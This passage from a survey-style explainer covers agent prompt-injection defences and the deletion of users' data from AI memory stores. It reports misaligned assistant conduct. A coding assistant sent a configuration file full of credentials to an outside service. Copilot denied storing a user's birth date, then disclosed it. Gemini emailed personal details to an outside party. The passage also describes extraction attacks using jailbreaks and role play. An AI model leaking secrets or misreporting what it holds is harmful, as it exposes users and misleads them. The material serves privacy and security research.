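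Girrens and Wang also exclude side channels below SPA's trusted software, which probably include timing. Kravchenko and colleagues leave timing out of APPA's guarantees too.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

A plan in SPA can allow for choices the planner foresees, such as booking a different day if Thursday is full, but it cannot respond to something unexpected, such as a clinic website that asks for an emailed code.

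Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All the tasks in *AgentDyn*'s own benchmark do, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. A defence called DRIFT, which makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it, completed 30% of these tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 53% for an unprotected agent. Nobody has published results for SPA on this benchmark, but it would probably do badly because its plans are fixed.

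A user can sometimes compensate by reading the result of one request and using it to write the next. This may partly explain why SPA scored higher on AgentDojo-MQ than on AgentDojo. The two sets also differ in request length and in what the agent remembers, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

PerMIT lets the agent revise its plan after the user has confirmed a value. Take two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted data. Jiang and colleagues prove that

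D₁ = D₂ implies B₁ = B₂,

where D is everything the program displayed for confirmation, with the decisions, and B is everything the planning model did. Hidden data can therefore affect the agent only through what the program displays. They checked the proof with Lean. It depends on correct source labels and accurate displays, and it does not guarantee that the user decides wisely.

### Trust in the configuration

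SPA's guarantees hold only if the developer has set the right labels, ceilings and floors and has connected each tool name to the right software. APPA doesn't need every tool to be labelled in advance. It marks an unlabelled tool's results as unknown and lets the agent work with them. If a later call needs the missing label, a trusted component must supply it, or APPA blocks the call.

The planner normally also reads the names and descriptions of the installed tools, which a dishonest supplier could use to influence the plan. SPA has an optional mode that prevents this. A model first invents the tools that the request seems to need, and another step matches them to real tools once the plan is complete. About three-quarters of runs failed at the matching step. In this mode SPA completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks without the flow checks and 6.7% with them, so for now developers have to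 trust the tool descriptions.

### Stored results without an expiry date

Girrens and Wang don't describe any way for stored results to expire or be deleted. SPA also stores more than the user asks it to keep. After Monday, the store would contain the full letter, the details extracted from it and the clinic's confirmation.

Wednesday's withdrawal affects none of these. A plan on Friday can retrieve the letter from SPA's own store without contacting the file service. The letter's label still keeps it away from tools with a public ceiling, but the assistant could pass it to any tool that accepts private data.

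A developer could add deletion to SPA, and PerMIT already has an operation that evicts an entry from memory. But deleting the letter from SPA's store would leave the extracted details behind. Those details have their own copy of the label, which marks them as private but doesn't identify the letter as their source.

Each stored description refers to the request that produced the result, so the program could delete everything from Monday. But that would also remove the clinic's confirmation, which the user still needs. It would also miss a summary that the assistant made from the stored letter on Thursday, because the summary's description refers to Thursday's request.

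SPA's plans contain the missing information, because every retrieval step names the stored result it uses and every later step names its inputs. A program that kept the plans could trace which results came from the letter without estimating influence, as NeuroTaint does. It would then have to delete those results, their descriptions, and any earlier requests that mention the diagnosis, since later planners also receive those requests.

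## Deleting information from an agent's memory and its other copies

Suppose the user asks the assistant, a week after the scan, to forget that they have epilepsy. By then, the fact may have left traces in several places. The surrounding program could delete only the neurologist's letter, delete the letter and everything derived from it, or keep all of it but leave it out of future answers.

| Entry | How it arose | Letter deleted | Letter and everything derived from it deleted | Kept but not used |
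|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | The assistant saved it on Monday | Gone | Gone | Still stored |
| Summary: "User is having tests for epilepsy" | A model summarised Monday's session | Remains | Gone | Still stored |
| Calendar: "Neurology, Thursday, 10:00" | The assistant booked the scan | Remains | Gone, if the program recorded the link | Still stored |
| Preference: "Takes the bus, don't suggest driving" | The assistant noticed repeated requests for bus times | Remains | Remains | Still stored |

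The preference is the hardest entry to deal with. The assistant inferred it from the user's requests rather than from the letter, although the user made those requests because the neurologist had advised against driving. The preference doesn't mention an illness, but together with the calendar entry it suggests one.

### Keeping information without using it

Leaving stored information out of answers is useful when facts change. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) presents RD-Forget, which keeps every observation in an archive and selects from it for each question. A language model sorts the relevant facts into slots, such as a person's current employer. When the question is about the present, the program leaves out any fact that has a newer one in the same slot. If the clinic moved the scan to Friday, the assistant would give only the new day, but it could still answer a question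 about the original date.

This makes answers more accurate. With GPT-5.6 Luna, RD-Forget answered 94% of 78 questions about updated facts correctly, compared with 60% when outdated facts could still be used. But it doesn't help a user who wants the diagnosis deleted, because the archive still contains the letter and a question about past hospital visits could retrieve it. Li and Li designed the system to handle facts that change and do not present it as a way to erase them.

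Many assistants put every saved memory into the context and rely on the model to ignore the irrelevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models this way on 200 questions for which some stored memories were irrelevant. Those memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause this failure, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in everyday use. The result still suggests that a user who wants a diagnosis kept out of unrelated conversations should not rely on the model to ignore it.

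### Asking an assistant to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems delete information when a user asks in conversation. Its benchmark, Bemula, has 50 invented dialogues with 746 sessions and 135 requests to forget. Some requests name a single fact, while others cover a period of time or a whole category, such as everything medical.

Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state the fact after the control version, since otherwise a system with a poor memory would get a perfect score. Bemula's 1,742 questions also test whether unrelated facts survive and whether the system can still learn new facts of the same kind. Bemula tests whether the deleted fact can be extracted through indirect questions, role play, a jailbreak prompt, yes/no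 guesses and questions that require several steps.

A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and every question about unrelated facts in the same dialogue. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none. Because a single wrong answer fails the request, the separate scores are more informative. The table shows them for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model with the best overall result.

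| Memory system | Forgot when asked directly | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| LangMem | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
| A-MEM | 29.5% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| SimpleMem | 17.9% | 84.7% | 20.0% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% |
| LightMem | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% |
| Plain retrieval of past messages | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% |

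Most deletion requests did not change what the systems had stored. The plain retrieval system has no way to delete anything and saves the request like any other message, so a user who wrote "Forget that I have epilepsy" would give it another copy of the diagnosis. SimpleMem writes notes on each stretch of conversation once and never edits them, and LightMem revises its memory only offline, after the dialogue.

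Other systems removed too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. When DeepSeek had the whole conversation in its context, it often refused to answer questions about unrelated facts. In 66 of its 81 failures on those questions, it replied that it didn't have the information.

Replacing a fact appeared to work better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and no system blocked more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it.

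These results depend on how each memory system responds to a deletion request. A surrounding program could instead recognise the request and delete the records itself, but it would first have to find them.

### Finding all the traces

*MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 hand-designed secrets spread over 15 invented histories. Each history covers one to three months and averages about 2,900 messages. The user states each secret and later asks the assistant to forget it. Some other messages support the secret without stating it, and some only look relevant.

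The following example uses the neurologist's letter. Suppose these three records survive after the program has deleted the letter and the summary:

- A: "Neurology, Thursday, 10:00"
- B: "User cannot drive at present"
- C: "Keep a record of sleep and missed tablets"

Suppose A reveals the diagnosis when combined with either B or C, but B and C together do not reveal it. Deleting A would prevent both inferences. If the user still needs A, the appointment, the program has to delete both B and C, because A and either one would still reveal the diagnosis.

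In general, let D be the set of messages that state the secret and 𝒮 the collection of smallest combinations that imply it. A set of deleted messages X is sufficient if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮.

The program must therefore delete every direct statement and at least one message from each combination. In MemCut, the average secret has about eight supporting messages, spread over eight sessions, and these messages form almost 16 combinations. Three well-chosen deletions are enough on average, and no secret needs more than five.

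Zhang and colleagues checked that the secrets could be recovered only by combining the evidence. A model recovered 96% to 99% of them from the combined evidence, but none from the best single message or from the question alone.

They compared three ways to delete a secret:

- **Disclosure deletion** removes the messages that state the secret and every stored entry derived from them.
- **Ranked cleanup** does the same, then searches the memory with the user's request, takes the 20 best matches and deletes the top ten.
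- **Model-guided cleanup** gives those 20 matches to a language model, which chooses the ten to delete.

After each deletion, a model answered a multiple-choice question about the secret and could decline to answer. In one version of the test, the model received whatever the assistant's own search found. In the other, it received every surviving record that came from the known evidence of the secret. The table shows the range across four models.

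| Memory design | From surviving evidence, after disclosure deletion | From surviving evidence, after model-guided cleanup | Through the assistant's own search, after model-guided cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 96–99% | 41–46% | 8–11% |
| Whole sessions | 97–99% | 54–64% | 4–11% |
| MemoryBank: messages and daily summaries | 93–99% | 72–76% | 13–17% |
| Nemori: rewritten narratives | 85–94% | 52–57% | 25–33% |
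| LightMem: summaries without the original text | 89–94% | 39–43% | 20–23% |

Ranked cleanup left 48% to 86% of the secrets recoverable from the surviving evidence, so letting a model choose helped. But the main problem was that the search often missed the supporting messages. Its 20 matches typically included only about half of those messages, and fewer in MemoryBank.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by varying the numbers of matches and deletions for 144 of the secrets. With DeepSeek and single-message storage, model-guided cleanup that searched for 20 matches and deleted ten left 52.1% of these secrets recoverable. Deleting all 20 reduced this only to 50.7% and removed about ten more irrelevant messages per secret. Searching for 60 matches but still deleting ten reduced it to 39.6% and removed slightly fewer irrelevant messages.

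Across all 132 settings they tried, the results closely followed

R ≈ 13(8.2 − k),

where R is the percentage of secrets still recoverable and k is the average number of supporting messages deleted per secret. Deleting four would leave about 55%. The formula describes these cleanup methods, and a method that picked the right three messages could do far better.

The hardest secrets involved links between people or companies. In one case, a user wanted the assistant to forget that their company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The evidence included messages about a contract, a company filing and a dinner, and the search ranked the relevant messages between 3rd and 141st. The top 20 results contained two of them, but deleting those two left other evidence for the same links. The top 50 contained both messages that established the marriage, and deleting them made the secret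 impossible to derive.

A search for "epilepsy" could also miss the note about buses, for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest that following the names in a request could find more of the evidence, because every supporting message in the example was one step away from a person or firm the user had named. They did not test this.

MemCut contains such trails by design, so it cannot show how often they occur in real memories. The test of surviving evidence also gives the model exactly the right records, whereas a thief who stole the memory store would have to find them among thousands of messages. A thief who already suspected epilepsy would know what to look for, though.

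### Why a failed answer does not prove deletion

After model-guided cleanup with DeepSeek and single-message storage, the assistant could answer only 10.3% of the questions through its own search. A user who tested it would probably conclude that it had forgotten nearly everything. Given the surviving evidence, the same model recovered 44.3% of the secrets. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of recoverable secrets that the assistant's search missed as

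(44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3 ≈ 77%.

This is a conservative estimate, because the assistant occasionally answered a question that the model failed to answer from the surviving evidence.

The cleanup partly causes this gap. The program deletes what its search finds easily, so most of what remains is hard for that search to find. A different question, a better search tool or a newer model could still retrieve it.

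An assistant may also withhold information it has. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) report that Microsoft's Copilot denied storing a user's date of birth when asked directly but disclosed it in response to a different prompt. They audited five commercial assistants in June and July 2026, using free accounts and two invented people with 83 personal details each. They chose unusual values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess, though this works less well for details with few possible values, such as relationship status.

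The researchers first deleted the chat history but kept the saved memories, then deleted both, waited 48 hours and asked again. Some accounts had received the details in ordinary conversation, and others in pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this", which an assistant may treat as an instruction to save the details. The table shows how often direct questions produced the true detail.

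| Assistant | Conversation: memories kept | Conversation: all deleted | Pasted text: memories kept | Pasted text: all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The fifth assistant, the companion chatbot Replika, still had rates of 13.4% and 17.8% after deletion. The details that resurfaced across the five products included medical conditions, sexual orientation and self-harm.

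The audit is good evidence that information can resurface after a user has followed the deletion instructions, but the exact rates are less reliable. Copilot's result after deletion varied between 1.9% and 23.8% depending on how the account had received the details. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so Jarin and colleagues had to repeat the procedure for deleting chats. The drop in Gemini's figures may therefore reflect the passage of time more than any additional deletion. The 48-hour wait was also short for systems that can take weeks to remove data, though a user would reasonably expect an assistant to stop using deleted data immediately.

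Users often cannot see what there is to delete. In the accounts trained through ordinary conversation, asking the assistants directly revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the 83 details than the products' memory pages showed. Gemini's page showed none of them. Before deletion, Gemini also disclosed 59 of the details at least once in emails to an outside recipient, although nobody had mentioned them in the current session. For a user who wants to keep a diagnosis from an employer, such emails are a more immediate problem than the assistant repeating it in a private chat.

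### Records of origin

A developer who can inspect the memory store has a better option than questioning the assistant. The program can record the sources of each entry when it saves the entry, and use those records when the user wants something deleted:

1. It finds every entry that lists the letter as a source.
2. It finds every entry made from those entries, and continues until it finds no more.
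3. It deletes entries that depend only on the letter. If an entry has other sources, it either deletes the entry or has a model rewrite it from what remains.

The records would lead to the summary even if a model had translated or reworded it so that a search for "epilepsy" would not find it.

In MemCut, disclosure deletion left 85% to 99% of the secrets recoverable even with complete records of origin, because most of the supporting evidence had come from separate messages. The note about buses is evidence of this kind. A method that relies on records of origin would also miss anything the user retyped, appointments the user copied by hand, and entries made before the program began keeping those records.

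Following the records can also delete too much. In Nemori, a single narrative may combine several messages, so removing one source removes the whole narrative. With DeepSeek, disclosure deletion reduced the share of recoverable secrets in Nemori from 98.2% to 85.1%, largely because supporting evidence disappeared along with the direct statements. This accidental deletion helped secrecy, but it could also remove the clinic's address or the time of a follow-up visit. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much useful information it removed. Rewriting mixed entries instead of deleting them would preserve more, but the rewritten text might still hint at the deleted fact.

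The records can also reveal sensitive information, as GAAP's log can. Someone who reads an entry marked "derived from neurology letter" learns that the letter existed, even after it has been deleted. A program could use random identifiers instead and remove them when the deletion is complete.

### Copies outside the memory store

Xie and colleagues note that agents with tools can leave supposedly forgotten values in caches, logs and external services, which Bemula does not test. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes such a case. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company that observed the sessions with its own monitoring product and has a commercial interest in such findings.

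A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. It eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

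Lampson's rule that a confined program keeps nothing between calls would not have helped, because the assistant could read the file again in every session. Deleting the file afterwards would not have removed the copies at the AI service. The company could make the leaked passwords useless by replacing them, but the user with the neurologist's letter has no similar remedy because a diagnosis cannot be replaced.

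Developers may also create lasting copies without noticing. When a developer approves a command in Anthropic's Claude Code and selects "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and agent memory files that developers had published. Common scanning tools often missed passwords typed into commands because the tools look for the distinctive formats of access keys.

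Deleting such a file from a project leaves its earlier versions in the project's version history. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, hundreds of the exposed secrets remained only in that history, because developers had since deleted the files. If an agent keeps its memory in a version-controlled folder, a deleted note about epilepsy would likewise remain in the history.

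### What providers keep

The user has even less influence over copies held by the company that runs the model. The table summarises terms that three providers published for consumer accounts in 2025. Companies revise these terms often, and business customers have separate ones.

| Provider | After the user deletes a chat | What may stay longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Removal from its systems within 30 days | Data it must keep for legal or security reasons, and data it has already separated from the account |
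| Anthropic (Claude) | Removal from its systems within 30 days | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking its rules |
| Google (Gemini) | Removal from the account, with deletion from its systems to follow | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Retention periods can be much longer if the user deletes nothing. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for chats from users who allow training on them. By default, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months, and it kept chats for up to 72 hours even when users had turned off activity saving.

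If a company restores Tuesday's backup on Friday, anything users deleted on Wednesday returns. To prevent this, the company has to keep a list of deletions and repeat those deletions after every restoration. The list should identify records by number, because a list that described what users had deleted would be another sensitive file.

Data is harder to remove from a trained model than from the assistant's memory store. A user who opts out can keep the letter out of future training, but opting out does not change a model that has already trained on it. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which says that erasing such data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

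A court can also override a provider's promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected chats from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, including ones that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

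In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's general obligation to preserve newly deleted chats, effective 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and chats from certain accounts that the news publishers had identified. In a related dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

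If someone discussed a diagnosis with ChatGPT in June 2025 and then deleted the chat, it would have disappeared from their account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy under the court order. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. This is a strong argument for not storing sensitive text in the first place.

### Destroying keys and checking hardware

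Encryption can solve part of the problem with backups. If each record has its own key, as suggested for GAAP's log, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy of the record unreadable, including copies in backups that are hard to edit.

Destroying an encryption key makes the data unreadable only if every stored copy is encrypted and nobody has copied the key. A specialised hardware module can block the export of keys and sign a statement that it has destroyed one. That statement is good evidence that the key inside the module is gone, but it doesn't show whether another program made a readable copy of the data beforehand.

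Derived entries need attention too. If the summary has an unrelated key, destroying the letter's key leaves the summary readable. A developer could compute the summary's key from the keys of all its sources, for instance

k(summary) = H(k(letter), k(confirmation)),

where H is a one-way function and the program never stores the result. Destroying the letter's key would then make the summary unreadable as well. It would also make the summary's harmless parts unreadable, which is the same loss as when Nemori deletes a whole narrative. Records like the note about buses would still have their own keys, because they do not come from the letter.

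Attested hardware addresses a different question, which is whether the provider's software keeps a copy at all. It works roughly as follows:

1. A protected part of the server's processor computes a fingerprint of the software that is running.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The user's device compares the fingerprint with that of software which independent experts have been able to inspect. It sends the letter only if they match, encrypted so that only that software can read it.

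If the inspected software never writes requests to permanent storage and clears them from memory afterwards, the user has fairly good evidence that the server kept nothing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, takes this approach and also destroys its storage keys. Its servers generate new keys at every restart and do not save the old ones. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.

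The evidence depends on the hardware and the quality of the inspection. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using a device that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can make an untrustworthy server appear genuine. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the provider has.

Neither technique can delete readable text that has already left the protected system. If the assistant had emailed the diagnosis to the employer on Friday, the manager could still read it even after the user destroyed every key and verified every server.
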